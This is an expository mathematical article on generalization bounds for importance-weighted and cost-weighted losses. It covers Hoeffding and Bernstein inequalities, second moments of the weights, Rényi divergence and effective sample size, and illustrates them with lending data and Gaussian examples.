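# Generalization bounds for importance-weighted and cost-weighted losses

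## How weights enter a loss and widen its range

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how far a model's average error on new cases can lie from its average error on its training data. Standard bounds assume that the training examples come from the same distribution as the new cases and that all mistakes are equally bad. Both assumptions often fail in practice. When the first fails, a learner can multiply the loss on each training example by a weight that corrects the mismatch, which is called importance weighting. When the second fails, the weight can express how bad the mistake is. Large weights of either kind widen the range of values the loss can take. Any bound that depends on that range then gets weaker, and with a large enough weight it rules out nothing.

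### Loss, risk and the meaning of a guarantee

Suppose a learner must predict a label y from an input x. The hypothesis class H is the set of candidate predictors, such as all linear rules or all neural networks with a given architecture. A loss function L scores each prediction against the true label. In classification, the usual choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one.

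The risk R(h) of a hypothesis h is its expected loss over the distribution of cases that matter. That distribution is unknown, so the learner instead computes the empirical risk, which is the average loss over n training examples, and typically picks the hypothesis that minimizes it. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, describes the motive as a hope that the two risks are not so different. A generalization bound limits how much they can differ.

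Such bounds hold "with probability at least 1 − δ", where the probability is over the draw of the training sample, since the risk of a given hypothesis is a fixed number. If a great many teams each collected a fresh sample and computed the bound with δ = 0.01, it would be true for at least about 99 teams in every 100. Any team whose bound was false could not tell this from its sample. In Alquier's example, a practitioner can certify that the risk is at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99.

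### Source and target

*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) introduces the problem of mismatch with the everyday example of lending. A bank finds out whether a customer repays only if it granted the loan. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect at Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Of 39,579 accepted applicants, 39% fell at least three consecutive months behind. Monedo had also approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally have turned away, and 66% of that group fell as far behind. Testing a credit model only on accepted customers therefore tends to overestimate its performance.

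Training examples come from the source distribution, Q (here, accepted applicants), and the guarantee should hold on the target distribution, P (here, everyone who applies). Most of the theory assumes covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs differs between Q and P but the distribution of the label given the input is the same. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give the example of hospitals whose patients differ in demographics while the relation between symptoms and disease stays the same.

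In lending, covariate shift means that an accepted and a rejected applicant with identical recorded attributes are equally likely to default, which can be false. Kozodoi and colleagues mention lenders who manually reject an applicant because of a court judgment, despite a favourable model score. If the model's inputs x do not include the judgment, rejected applicants are more likely to default than accepted applicants with the same x, and no weight computed from x can correct for this.

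### Why the weighted average is unbiased

The importance weight of an input is w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). An input twice as common among all applicants as among accepted ones gets weight 2. The weighted empirical risk is the average of w(x_i) times the loss on example i, over the n training examples. Writing L_h(x) for the loss of h at x, its expectation under the source is

E_Q[w(x) L_h(x)] = Σ Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x)) · L_h(x) = Σ P(x) L_h(x) = R(h).

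Q cancels, leaving the risk on the target. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples is the target risk. Setting the loss to 1 everywhere in the same calculation shows that importance weights average exactly 1 under the source. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace importance weighting to work on importance sampling from 1951, and its use against covariate shift to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

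The cancellation needs Q(x) to be positive wherever P(x) is. If a lender never accepts a certain kind of applicant, it has no accepted customers of that kind to give more weight. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that a reweighted training set still consists of accepted clients, so it misses the regions where there are only rejected ones.

In a hypothetical example, half of a lender's applicants are low-risk and default 20% of the time, and the other half are high-risk and default 80% of the time. The lender accepts 90% of the low-risk applicants and 10% of the high-risk ones, so 90% of accepted customers are low-risk. Each customer's weight is their group's share of applicants divided by its share of accepted customers, which is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for low-risk customers and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for high-risk ones. A hypothesis that predicts everyone will repay is wrong for 26% of accepted customers and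 50% of applicants. Weighting the errors on accepted customers recovers the error rate for applicants: 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.5.

But the correction also widens the range of the loss, which used to be 0 or 1 on each example and can now be 5. Among 100 accepted customers, about ten high-risk ones carry half of the total weight, so the estimate depends largely on how those ten turn out. The problem is worse when the weights have a heavy tail, because a small subset of the source samples then dominates the average, as *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) points out.

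A weighted estimate can be unbiased and still scatter widely, and in practice weighting may help only slightly. Kozodoi and colleagues found that reweighting the training data at Monedo lowered the share of bad loans among the applicants a model would accept from 23.9% to 23.5%. When they used reweighting to estimate a model's performance, it ranked slightly below ignoring the rejected applicants. They had to estimate the weights from data with 2,409 features, so these results reflect errors in the weights as well as the scatter that even correct weights produce.

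### Weights that express a cost

Cost weights come instead from a table of the cost of each prediction for each true class, as in Elkan's (2001) *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The best prediction has the lowest expected cost given the class probabilities, and it need not be the most probable class. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. One widely used set of German credit data assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults and 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, although Elkan disputes the bookkeeping behind these figures. With these costs, a weighted loss counts the first kind of mistake as 5 and the second as 1.

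Both kinds of weight multiply the loss, but they differ in where their values come from. An importance weight measures how much more common an input is in the target than in the source, so it has one correct value. A cost weight expresses a preference, so people choose it, and cost weights need not average to 1 or any other particular value. Elkan notes that multiplying every cost by the same positive constant leaves the optimal decisions unchanged, since this only changes the unit of cost. A cost of 5 is therefore large only relative to the other costs, whereas an importance weight of 5 is large in itself because the average is fixed at 1.

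Importance weights adjust an estimate from one population so that it applies to another, while cost weights change what is averaged over the same population, from a rate of mistakes to an expected cost. A lender may want both, in which case the factors multiply. With importance weights up to 5 and costs up to 5, the loss on a single customer can reach 25.

### Hoeffding's inequality and the factor M

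Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, is the classical tool for turning a range into a guarantee. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form, for a sum of independent random variables that are each bounded within their own interval. The probability that the sum differs from its expectation by t or more is at most 2 exp(−2t²/S), where S is the sum of the squared interval lengths.

For the average of n losses that lie between 0 and 1, with source and target the same, S equals n and t equals nε. The probability of an error of ε or more is then at most 2 exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the usual form. For a hypothesis fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk and the empirical risk differ by at most

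√( log(2/δ) / (2n) ),

where log is the natural logarithm.

Now suppose that source and target differ and that no weight exceeds M. The weighted loss lies between 0 and M, each interval is M times as long, and the same steps lead to the first proposition of Cortes and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk on the target and the weighted empirical risk differ by at most

M √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

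M multiplies the whole error term. To get back to a given precision ε, the learner needs n = M² log(2/δ) / (2ε²) examples, so the sample must grow with the square of the largest weight. With δ = 0.05 the figures are these:

| Largest weight M | Error term with 10,000 examples | Examples needed for an error term of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0136 | about 18,400 |
| 10 | 0.136 | about 1.84 million |
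| 100 | 1.36 | about 184 million |

With importance weights the risk still lies between 0 and 1, so an error term of 1.36 is useless. With cost weights the risk can be as high as 100, but an error term of 1.36 is still usually too large, because people tend to assign large costs to rare mistakes. A mistake that has a cost of 100 and happens once in a thousand cases adds 0.1 to the risk, which is less than a tenth of the error term.

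The square comes from the proof. Alquier first bounds the expected value of exp(tn(R − R̂)), where R̂ is the empirical risk and t is any positive number. For a loss between 0 and M, the bound is exp(nt²M²/8). By Markov's inequality, the probability that R exceeds R̂ by more than ε is then at most exp(nt²M²/8 − ntε). Setting t = 4ε/M² minimizes this bound, giving exp(−2nε²/M²). Allowing for errors in both directions doubles this bound.

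The argument uses only one fact about the weighted loss, its range M. The first step therefore has to hold for the worst variable with that range, one that equals 0 half the time and M the other half. Importance weights average 1, so they cannot behave like that when M is large. For example, a weight of 100 can occur in at most one source example in a hundred. But the bound does not depend on how rare the large weights are, so it is the same whether one example in a hundred or one in a billion has a weight of 100.

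All this holds for a single hypothesis fixed before seeing the data, but a real learner chooses its hypothesis afterwards. For a finite class, the standard remedy is the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of all the hypotheses. This replaces log(2/δ) with log(2|H|/δ), where |H| is the number of hypotheses. With 10,000 examples and no weights, going from one hypothesis to a million raises the error term only from 0.0136 to 0.0296, a much smaller increase than allowing even a single weight of 10 would cause.

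### Two nearly identical distributions

Importance weights can be unbounded. Each weight is the target density divided by the source density, so it grows without limit wherever the source density vanishes faster than the target density. Weights can be unbounded even on a bounded interval. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the source is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target has density −log(x), so the weight goes to infinity as x approaches 0. They observe that much existing work assumes weights that are either bounded or known exactly, and that both conditions often fail in practice.

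The most telling example is also the mildest. It comes from the statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), a commentary on the paper by Cortes and colleagues. The source is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is the same curve shifted to mean 0.05. The two are so close that no event has probabilities differing by more than two percentage points. The weight works out as

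w(x) = exp(0.05x − 0.00125).

At x = 3, which few source examples exceed, the weight is 1.16, and at x = −3 it is 0.86. A weight of 10 would require an example more than 46 standard deviations above the mean, which no sample will contain. But the weight grows without bound as x increases, so M is infinite, and so is Hoeffding's error term at every sample size. Cortes and colleagues show that the same happens for any two Gaussians with equal variances and different means, however small the difference.

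But weighting does almost no harm here, because nearly every example gets a weight close to 1. Shalizi observes that the huge weights occur only where both distributions put almost no probability. The average squared weight, which takes that rarity into account, is about 1.0025, compared with exactly 1 when there is no shift.

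## The second moment of the weights and the Rényi divergence

The second moment of the weights is the average squared weight under the source, E_Q[w²]. It stayed close to 1 for the two nearly identical Gaussians. The variance of an average of n independent terms is the variance of one term divided by n, so a small second moment keeps the weighted empirical risk close to the true risk in most samples.

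Cancelling one factor of Q gives another way to compute it:

E_Q[w²] = Σ Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x))² = Σ P(x) · (P(x)/Q(x)) = E_P[w].

The second moment is therefore the average weight over target examples. In the lending example, where half of all applicants have weight 0.56 and half have weight 5, it is 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 5 ≈ 2.78.

The weights average 1 under the source, so their variance is E_Q[w²] − 1, which is 1.78 here. This variance is the chi-square divergence of P from Q, usually written Σ (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x). Substituting P(x) = w(x)Q(x) turns each term into Q(x)(w(x) − 1)².

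### The Rényi divergence as a family of averages

The second moment belongs to a family of measures that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced. For an order α that is positive and not equal to 1, the Rényi divergence of P from Q is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log Σ P(x) (P(x)/Q(x))^(α−1).

Its exponential, written d_α, is easier to interpret:

d_α = exp(D_α) = ( E_P[w^(α−1)] )^(1/(α−1)).

For an order α above 1, d_α is the (α − 1)th root of the average of w^(α − 1) over the target. When α = 2, the power is 1, so d_2 = E_P[w], which is the second moment of the weights. When α = 3, d_3 is the root mean square of the weights over the target. As α grows, the largest weights contribute more of the average, and in the limit d_∞ is the largest weight, M. (Cortes and colleagues use logarithms and powers to base 2, which gives the same d_α.) As α approaches 1, D_α becomes the better-known Kullback–Leibler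 divergence.

In the lending example d_2 is 2.78, d_3 is 3.56 and d_∞ is 5. The increase is no accident. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove that the divergence never falls as the order rises. For orders above 1 the argument is short. Take α < β and let s = (β − 1)/(α − 1), which is greater than 1. The function t^s is then convex, so by Jensen's inequality

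( E_P[w^(α−1)] )^s ≤ E_P[w^(β−1)].

Taking the root of order β − 1 on both sides gives d_α ≤ d_β. The largest weight M is thus the greatest member of the family, and d_2 can be finite even when M is infinite.

d_α is the same for every order α exactly when the target is the source restricted to some event. Suppose the target is a subgroup that makes up 1% of the source. Its members have weight 100, everyone else has weight 0, and d_α is 100 for every α. Even here, the second moment is a better guide to the error than M. Hoeffding's error term is proportional to M, which is 100, while the standard deviation of the weights is √(d_2 − 1), or about 10.

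### The second moment of the weighted loss

The weighted empirical risk averages w times the loss, not w alone. For a loss between 0 and 1, the square of the weighted loss is at most w², so its second moment is at most d_2. But this ignores how good the hypothesis is. If a hypothesis is rarely wrong, its weighted loss is zero on most examples, whatever their weights. A lemma of Cortes and colleagues takes this into account. For any α ≥ 1,

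E_Q[w² L_h²] ≤ d_(α+1) · R(h)^(1−1/α).

The proof starts with the same cancellation as before, which turns the left side into Σ P w L_h². For α > 1, split each term into two factors, P^(1/α) · w and P^(1−1/α) · L_h². Hölder's inequality, which bounds a sum of products by a product of two sums, then gives

Σ P w L_h² ≤ ( Σ P w^α )^(1/α) · ( Σ P L_h^(2α/(α−1)) )^(1−1/α).

The first factor is d_(α+1) by definition. In the second, the loss is between 0 and 1 and its exponent is greater than 1, so raising it to that power cannot increase it. The sum is therefore at most Σ P L_h = R(h), which completes the proof. At α = 1 the lemma reduces to the simple bound d_2.

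The paper states the condition as α > 0, but the lemma can fail when α < 1. If a hypothesis is always wrong, its loss and risk are both 1, so the left side is d_2 and the right side is d_(α+1), which is usually smaller than d_2 when α < 1.

Raising α increases the divergence term but decreases the factor that depends on the risk. One example is a hypothesis with a risk of 0.01 and two Gaussians of variance 1 whose means differ by 1. For these Gaussians, the general formula of van Erven and Harremoës gives d_α = exp(α/2).

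| α | d_(α+1) | R^(1−1/α) | Bound on the second moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 1 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 4.48 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 7.39 | 0.046 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 245 | 0.016 | 3.9 |
| ∞ | ∞ | 0.01 | ∞ |

The best choice here is close to α = 3, which improves on d_2 by a factor of eight. Not much further improvement is possible, because the second moment would be about 0.25 if all the errors fell on the inputs with the largest weights. For a hypothesis with a high risk, the second factor is close to 1 at every α, so α = 1 is about as good as any other value. When the weights have a modest upper bound M, a large α can be best, since the bound on the second moment approaches M · R(h) as α grows.

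### Gaussians with different means

Let the source be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the target be the same curve shifted to mean μ. The weight is w(x) = exp(μx − μ²/2), and its square is exp(2μx − μ²). Under the source, the expectation of exp(tx) is exp(t²/2) for any t. Setting t = 2μ gives

d_2 = exp(−μ²) · exp(2μ²) = exp(μ²).

This is about 2.7 for a shift of one standard deviation, 55 for two and 8,100 for three.

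Small shifts in many inputs add up in the same way. Rényi divergences add over independent coordinates, so the values of d_2 multiply. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) works out the case of a shift λ in each of k coordinates, for which d_2 = exp(kλ²). A shift of 0.05 in each coordinate is harmless in one dimension but gives a d_2 of about 12 in 1,000 dimensions and 22,000 in 4,000.

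They also tested the effect on decision trees. In their simulation, the label depended only on the first coordinate, each training set had a million examples, and the learner used the exact weights. Over 50 repetitions per setting, the test error rose as they added coordinates. Decision trees cope fairly well with irrelevant inputs, so the weights are a plausible cause, though the experiment does not fully separate their effect from that of the irrelevant inputs.

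Maia Polo and Vicente prove that dropping an input never increases d_2, and they recommend selecting features before weighting. In their simulation this would solve the problem, because the first coordinate alone has d_2 = exp(λ²). In real data, a dropped input may help determine the label. The covariate-shift assumption can then fail, as it does when a lender's model leaves out court judgments.

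### Gaussians with different spreads

Now let the means be equal and the standard deviations differ. The second moment is the integral of P²/Q, whose integrand is a constant times

exp( −x² · (1/σ_P² − 1/(2σ_Q²)) ).

The integral converges only if the bracket is positive, that is, if 2σ_Q² > σ_P². Then

d_2 = σ_Q² / ( σ_P √(2σ_Q² − σ_P²) ).

The source must therefore have a standard deviation of more than about 0.707 times that of the target. At σ_Q = 0.75σ_P, d_2 is only 1.59, even though the weights are unbounded, but at about 0.707σ_P it is infinite. Higher orders require a wider source, because d_α is finite only if ασ_Q² > (α − 1)σ_P². At σ_Q = 0.75σ_P, this holds for orders up to about 2.29, so d_3 is already infinite. At σ_Q = 0.3σ_P, it holds only up to about 1.10.

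A source that is too wide increases d_2 much less than one that is too narrow. With σ_Q = 10σ_P, d_2 is 7.1, while with σ_Q = 0.1σ_P it is infinite. Extra width can even compensate for a wrong mean. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) gives a formula for Gaussians that differ in both mean and variance. In one dimension, it multiplies the expression above by exp(μ²/(2σ_Q² − σ_P²)), where μ is the difference between the means. With σ_P = 1 and μ = 3, doubling σ_Q from 1 to 2 lowers d_2 from about 8,100 to 5.5.

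Infinite variance is also a problem in reinforcement learning, where a learner may reuse actions chosen under an earlier policy and must weight them to account for the change in policy. *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026) points out that the variance of these weights can be infinite even for simple policies, such as Gaussian ones, and that most analyses assume a uniform upper bound on it.

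### When a few extreme points decide the result

Cortes and colleagues describe a case that might look easy: both means are 0, σ_Q is 1 and σ_P is 10. The source lies in the middle of the target, so source examples do carry information about it. But the weight is

w(x) = 0.1 · exp(0.495x²),

which is 0.1 at the centre, 8.6 at x = 3, 275 at x = 4 and about 23,700 at x = 5. The largest weight in a sample of n examples is of order n^0.99, according to their estimate. The total weight cannot grow much faster than that, so collecting more data hardly dilutes the most extreme points.

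In a sample of 10,000, about 27 points will lie beyond 3 in either direction, and there is roughly an even chance that none will lie beyond 4. The target has 69% of its probability beyond 4, so the weights in a sample with no points there sum to about 3,100 instead of 10,000. The points beyond 3 account for about a quarter of that total. If a point at 5 appears, its weight exceeds that of all the others combined. The estimate is still unbiased, but only because rare samples with very large estimates offset the many that are too low.

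Means that are far apart cause a similar failure. With unit variances and a shift of 10, even a source point at x = 4 has a weight of about 0.00005. For a typical sample, the estimated probabilities of any event and its complement are then both near 0. Dividing the weights by their sum makes the two estimates sum to 1, but the largest weight then tends to dominate the rest.

The two-dimensional experiment that opens the 2010 paper shows how this can affect a learner. The target is an even mixture of two Gaussians centred at (0, 0) and (0, 2), and the source is an even mixture of two centred at (0, 0) and (2, 0). Labels are positive inside the unit circle around the origin and negative outside it. The learner picks the line tangent to the circle that has the lowest weighted empirical risk.

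Cortes and colleagues ran the experiment 40 times at each of two ratios of σ_Q to σ_P. At 0.75 the error fell quickly as the sample grew. At 0.3 it was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points, and it varied widely between runs. (The paper's text inverts the ratio at one point, but the caption and the later analysis agree that the source is the narrower distribution.)

The weights are unbounded at both ratios, so the largest weight cannot explain the difference. The second moment is finite at 0.75 and infinite at 0.3, which fits the results. Two ratios are too few to show that learning starts to fail at exactly 0.707. A source at 0.3 also covers much less of the target, which could contribute to the difference.

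### Effective sample size

A common way to express d_2 is as a loss of data. The effective sample size is the number of examples drawn directly from the target that would give an estimate with the same variance as the n weighted examples. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the idea to a 1992 report by Augustine Kong. The exact value depends on the quantity the learner wants to estimate and is rarely computable, so in practice people use the approximation

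n / (1 + Var_Q(w)) = n / d_2.

Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives a short derivation that treats the weights as fixed. Suppose that the values Y_i are independent and all have variance σ². The weighted average Σ w_i Y_i / Σ w_i then has variance σ² Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)². A plain average of n_e values has variance σ²/n_e, and the two are equal when

n_e = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

A learner can compute the effective sample size n_e from the sample. As n grows, the average weight tends to 1 and the average squared weight tends to d_2, so n_e/n tends to 1/d_2 if d_2 is finite. The derivation of n_e is heuristic because real weights depend on the same inputs as the losses they multiply.

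For 10,000 source examples, n/d_2 gives the following values.

| Source and target | Largest weight | d_2 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending example | 5 | 2.78 | 3,600 |
| Means differ by 0.05 | ∞ | 1.0025 | 9,975 |
| Means differ by 1 | ∞ | 2.72 | 3,679 |
| Means differ by 2 | ∞ | 54.6 | 183 |
| Means differ by 3 | ∞ | 8,103 | 1.2 |
| Equal means, σ_Q = 0.75σ_P | ∞ | 1.59 | 6,285 |
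| Equal means, σ_Q = 2σ_P | 2 | 1.51 | 6,614 |
| Equal means, σ_Q = 0.1σ_P | ∞ | ∞ | 0 |

This kind of collapse happens in practice. Owen wanted to estimate the probability that a simulated software project would take more than 70 days, which happened in only 2 of 10,000 ordinary runs. Drawing every task's duration from a distribution with four times the mean made long projects common, but after weighting, the 10,000 draws had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one draw carried 43% of the weight.

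*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) describes an attempt to evaluate a stroke treatment policy using the records of 44,894 patients whose doctors had made their own treatment decisions. The effective sample size was 93.6 patients, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10^14.

The same measure is now used as a diagnostic in training language models, where the weight of a generated text is a product of one ratio per token (a word or part of a word). Small changes in the probability of each token can therefore produce very uneven weights, and a few texts may dominate an update (*Stable Asynchrony*, 2026).

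A weakness of effective sample size for learning is that it ignores the loss, so the same weights can work well for one purpose and badly for another. In a later run, Owen lengthened only the four tasks that determined the project's finishing date and made 200,000 draws. Their effective sample size was only about 7,470, but the variance of the estimate was about 1,200 times lower than with ordinary simulation.

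The effective sample size computed from a sample can also be far too high. When Elvira and colleagues estimated the mean of a Gaussian from a source with a shifted mean, the computed value exceeded the true effective sample size, by more as the shift grew. The computed value always lies between 1 and n, so it cannot show that the variance is infinite. In the case with σ_P = 10 and σ_Q = 1, a sample of 10,000 with no point beyond 4 would typically give a value near 170, while n/d_2 is 0.

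## Bounds when the largest weight is finite

For a loss between 0 and 1, the variance of the weighted empirical risk is at most d_2/n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the weighted empirical risk is therefore within √(d_2/(δn)) of the risk with probability at least 1 − δ. With d_2 = 5, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this error term is 0.1, which is usable. But the 1/δ factor makes the bound far too loose when a learner chooses among many hypotheses. With a million hypotheses, the union bound divides δ by a million, and the error term rises to 100.

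In Hoeffding's inequality, by contrast, δ enters only through a logarithm, but M multiplies the whole error term. Sergei Bernstein's inequality, formulated in the late 1920s, keeps the logarithmic dependence on δ and also uses the variance.

### Deriving the bound

*Bernstein-type and Bennett-type inequalities* (2024) gives Bernstein's inequality for sums of independent variables. For the average of n variables that have mean 0 and variance σ² and never exceed K, the probability that the average is ε or more is at most

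exp( −nε² / (2(σ² + Kε/3)) ).

The proof is shortest when each variable Z lies between −K and K. Like the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, it starts by bounding the expected value of exp(tZ) for a positive t. In the series exp(tZ) = 1 + tZ + t²Z²/2 + t³Z³/6 + …, the second term has expectation 0 and the third has expectation t²σ²/2. For higher powers, Z^k is at most K^(k−2) · Z², so K affects the bound only from the cubic term onwards. Because k! is at least 2 · 3^(k−2), the expected value of the series is at most 1 + (t²σ²/2)/(1 − Kt/3). Markov's inequality with t = ε/(σ² + Kε/3) then gives the result.

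Cortes and colleagues apply this to Z_i = R(h) − w(x_i)L_h(x_i), for a hypothesis h fixed in advance. The average of the Z_i is the amount by which the weighted empirical risk falls short of the risk. Each Z_i has mean 0, because the weighted loss is unbiased. Its absolute value is at most M, because the weighted loss lies between 0 and M and the risk between 0 and 1. Its variance is E_Q[w²L_h²] − R(h)², which is at most d_2. The probability of a shortfall greater than ε is therefore at most

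exp( −nε² / (2(d_2 + Mε/3)) ).

Setting this equal to δ gives a quadratic equation for ε:

ε² − (2M log(1/δ)/(3n)) · ε − 2d_2 log(1/δ)/n = 0.

Its positive root is

ε = M log(1/δ)/(3n) + √( (M log(1/δ)/(3n))² + 2d_2 log(1/δ)/n ).

The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, which leads to a simpler and slightly weaker bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ weighted empirical risk + 2M log(1/δ)/(3n) + √( 2d_2 log(1/δ)/n ).

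Replacing d_2 with M²/4 in the last term gives Hoeffding's one-sided error term, M√(log(1/δ)/(2n)). This is because M²/4 is the largest variance that a variable between 0 and M can have. Bernstein's inequality uses a bound on the actual variance instead.

M appears only in a term that shrinks as 1/n, while the square-root term shrinks as 1/√n, the rate at which ordinary scatter in an average falls. The M term shrinks faster because it accounts for error from a few unexpected heavy examples, each of which contributes at most M/n to the average. At δ = 0.05, the M term equals the contribution of two examples with the largest weight.

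### A group that the source nearly misses

Suppose that a group makes up 4% of the target but only 0.04% of the source. Its members have weight 100 and everyone else has weight 0.96, so M is 100 and d_2 is 4.92, or roughly 5. A sample of 10,000 contains about four members of the group. With d_2 = 5 and δ = 0.05, the error terms are these:

| Examples | M term | Square-root term | Bernstein total | Hoeffding |
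|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.547 | 2.54 | 13.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.200 | 0.173 | 0.373 | 4.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.055 | 0.075 | 1.36 |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0055 | 0.0057 | 0.14 |

With 10,000 examples, the error term in Hoeffding's bound exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative for a risk of at most 1. The error term in Bernstein's bound is 0.075. The Hoeffding column uses the two-sided bound; the one-sided error term is about 10% smaller, or 1.22 for 10,000 examples. An error term of 0.01 requires about 340,000 examples with Bernstein's bound and 184 million with Hoeffding's.

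The M term is the larger of the two until

n = 2M² log(1/δ) / (9d_2),

which is about 1,330 here. It fades slowly after that, because the ratio of the two terms falls only as 1/√n. At 10,000 examples the M term is still more than a third of the other, and it drops to a tenth at about 133,000.

When the weights are small, Hoeffding's inequality can give a tighter bound than Bernstein's. With no weights, M and d_2 are both 1, and Hoeffding's one-sided term is half of Bernstein's square-root term. For large n, Bernstein's bound is smaller whenever d_2 is less than M²/4. The lending example meets this condition, since d_2 is 2.78 and the largest weight, M, is 5.

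### Hypotheses with a low risk

The full theorem of Cortes and colleagues replaces d_2 with their lemma's sharper bound on the second moment, minus R(h)². The unknown risk R(h) then appears on both sides of the inequality, so one has to solve for it.

When the weighted empirical risk is exactly 0, a more direct argument bounds the risk under the 0-1 loss. No weight exceeds M, so a hypothesis with risk R must be wrong on at least a fraction R/M of source examples. The probability that n source examples include none of these mistakes is at most exp(−nR/M). With probability at least 1 − δ, a fixed hypothesis therefore either has a nonzero weighted empirical risk or has a risk of at most M log(1/δ)/n. For M = 100 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.030, less than half of the general error term, and it falls as 1/n.

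A hypothesis that is wrong on the whole rare group and right everywhere else has a target risk of 0.04. Its mistakes make up 0.04% of source examples, so a sample of 10,000 has about a 1.8% chance of containing none of them. In that case, the hypothesis has zero error on the sample.

### Errors in the two directions

An upper bound on the risk only has to account for samples whose weighted empirical risk is too low. For this direction, Bernstein's inequality needs only an upper limit on R(h) − w(x)L_h(x). Since the weighted loss is never negative, this difference is at most R(h), which is at most 1, so K can be 1 instead of M. In the example, this shrinks the first term from 0.020 to 0.0002.

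Maurer (2003), in *A Bound on the Deviation Probability for Sums of Non-Negative Random Variables*, removes even that remainder. The proof rests on the fact that e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 when x is not negative. Taking x to be t times the weighted loss gives

E_Q[exp(−t w L_h)] ≤ 1 − tR(h) + t²d_2/2 ≤ exp(−tR(h) + t²d_2/2).

By Markov's inequality, the probability of a shortfall of ε or more is then at most exp(−ntε + nt²d_2/2). The best choice, t = ε/d_2, makes this exp(−nε²/(2d_2)). So with probability at least 1 − δ,

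R(h) ≤ weighted empirical risk + √( 2d_2 log(1/δ)/n ).

This lowers the error term in the example from 0.075 to 0.055. The inequality also holds for a fixed hypothesis when M is infinite, provided d_2 is finite. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) uses it to show that the sum of the weights rarely falls far below its expectation, and describes the result as more or less standard.

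The two directions differ because of rare examples with large weights. Missing them from the sample lowers the estimate only by their average contribution, but one too many can add as much as M/n. An upper bound on how far the weighted empirical risk exceeds the true risk therefore still needs the M term.

Whether overestimates or underestimates are more harmful depends on whether the learner minimizes a loss or maximizes a reward. *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini, 2023) studies learning from logs of past decisions, such as which advertisement to show. The learner maximizes a weighted reward, where the weight is the probability of the logged action under a new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Overestimates are the dangerous error here, because an action that the old policy rarely took can falsely appear to earn a huge reward.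 Rewriting a loss as a reward (1 minus the loss) therefore moves the heavy tail to the side that misleads the learner.

For rewards, the 1/n term can make the bound useless. In some experiments by Gabbianelli and colleagues, the old policy gave certain actions probabilities as low as 10^−100, so a weight could be as large as 10^100. No data set is large enough to make M/n small with such weights. Gabbianelli and colleagues recommend treating the two tails separately and avoiding two-sided inequalities for weighted estimates.

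### From one hypothesis to many

M and d_2 depend on the two distributions and not on the hypothesis, so for a finite class the union bound only replaces log(1/δ) with log|H| + log(1/δ) in both terms. With a million hypotheses, the logarithm rises from 3.0 to 16.8. In the example with a sample of 10,000, the M term becomes 0.112 and the square-root term 0.130, for a total of 0.242. The M term is now the larger term up to a sample size of about 7,500 instead of 1,330. Maurer's inequality again removes the M term and leaves 0.130.

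A learner usually also wants to know how its choice compares with the best hypothesis in the class. Let ĥ be the hypothesis with the lowest weighted empirical risk and h* the one with the lowest true risk. The argument has three steps, which Gabbianelli and colleagues also use in their version for rewards:

- The risk of ĥ exceeds its weighted empirical risk by at most √(2d_2 log(2|H|/δ)/n). The union bound is necessary here because ĥ depends on the sample.
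- The weighted empirical risk of ĥ is no higher than that of h*, by the choice of ĥ.
- The weighted empirical risk of h* exceeds its true risk by at most the Bernstein error term with δ/2 in place of δ. The sample has no influence on which hypothesis is h*, so this step needs no union bound.

In the example, the first step contributes 0.132 to the bound and the third contributes 0.085, so the risk of ĥ is within 0.22 of the lowest risk in the class. M appears only in the third step, where it is not multiplied by the number of hypotheses.

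For an infinite class, log|H| is infinite, so the bound needs another measure of the class's size. One such measure is the growth function. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri, 2013) defines it as the largest number of different labelings that the class can produce on n points. The rules "positive if x exceeds c" form an infinite class, since c can be any number, but they can label 10,000 points in only 10,001 ways. The union bound does not apply directly to these labelings because they depend on where the points fall. The usual proof first compares the sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size, then counts labelings on all 2n points, which worsens the bound by constant factors.

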